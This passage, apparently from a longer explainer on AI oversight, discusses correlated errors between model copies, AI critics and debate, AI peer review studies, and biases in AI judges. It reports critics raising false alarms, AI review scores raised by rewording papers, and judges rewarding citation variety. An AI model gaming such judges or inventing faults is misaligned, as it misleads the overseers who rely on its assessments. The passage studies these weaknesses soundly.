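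Errors can coincide in the same way. Suppose each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 20%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | The copies agree | The agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 86% |
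| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation rises, the copies agree more often, but their agreement means less. At a correlation of 1, the second copy adds nothing.

A model from another company may make different mistakes, though it could share some if the two companies trained on similar text. The second model helps more if it also works from different evidence. Two models that read the same faulty summary of the bank's records will probably both repeat the fault, while one that queries the database might not. The overseer should also collect both answers before either model sees the other's. Otherwise the models may converge on one answer, as the three graders in New York did.

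### AI critics and debates

A second AI can also look for faults in the first one's work. In an early experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

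False alarms take up the overseer's time, but a critic that raises quite a few of them can still be useful. Suppose six of the report's sixty references are bad, and a critic flags 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones (invented figures). On average it flags nine references, of which 3.6 are bad. If the overseer opens those nine, she finds about four times as many bad references as she would by opening nine at random. About 5% of the unflagged references are also bad, so she should open a few of those to see what the critic misses.

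In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using two-choice questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine, so the judges could rely on verified evidence and not just on how well each side argued.

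Zachary Kenton and colleagues found later in 2024 that debate helped AI judges less consistently when the judges could already see everything the debaters could. The bank's overseer is more like Khan's judges, because the AI systems can read far more of the records than she can. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reported that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading two AI systems argue than after consulting one. But a debate won't expose an error that neither side has noticed.

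### AI peer reviewers

Peer review has become the largest test of AI critics. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave all 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two by people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review.

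In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). The AI reviews were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors of their own. About 49% of the reviewers and committee members who answered thought the AI had missed points that a person would have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

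Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 faults in published papers. The AAAI system, which reviews each paper in several stages, found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the faults in how a paper presented its significance. The test did not count false alarms, so a system could have improved its score by flagging more faults, whether or not they were real.

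More recently, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. They used 134 reviews that a Harvard service had paid experts to write, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 manuscripts. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review in at least 87% of them, overall and on every topic. Claims in the AI reviews were incorrect about a third as often as claims in the human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that three former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases, after each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which.

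These reviews were meant to help authors revise their drafts. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved, and the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that publication decisions still need an accountable editor.

AI verdicts on papers have been much less consistent than AI comments. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles from leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. A verdict that is the same for every paper has a likelihood ratio of 1. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the harsh verdicts may have been fair,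 because published papers have faults too, but verdicts that differ so widely can't all be right.

Older models erred in the other direction. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. Verma compares these rates with the conference's own, which was under 25%, but the comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of its submissions.

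Letting human reviewers use AI seems to change little. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores or decisions, although reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment probably understates the effect of AI help.

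### What sways an AI judge

Presentation can sway AI judges as well as people. Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, a July Science News article, that AI could ease the crisis in peer review but has problems of its own. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording a paper without changing its science could raise its scores from AI reviewers. An editor who relied on such scores would again be rewarding presentation, in whatever form the AI scores highly.

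Citations sway AI judges too. In the larger of the two datasets that Hou and colleagues analysed, making an answer's citations one standard deviation more varied raised its chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with four AI judges, compared with 1.8 with human judges. The AI judges could not open the cited papers, so they were rewarding how varied the reference list looked. Telling the AI judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions. Training may work better than instructions, since the one model built specifically to judge answers showed almost no preference for length in the larger dataset.

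An AI check can also leave the reader with a second report to judge. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, tried to reproduce the economists' analyses, and a third checked the results. The audit listed problems but came without data or code, so readers could not rerun it to find out whether the mistakes were the economists' or the agents'.
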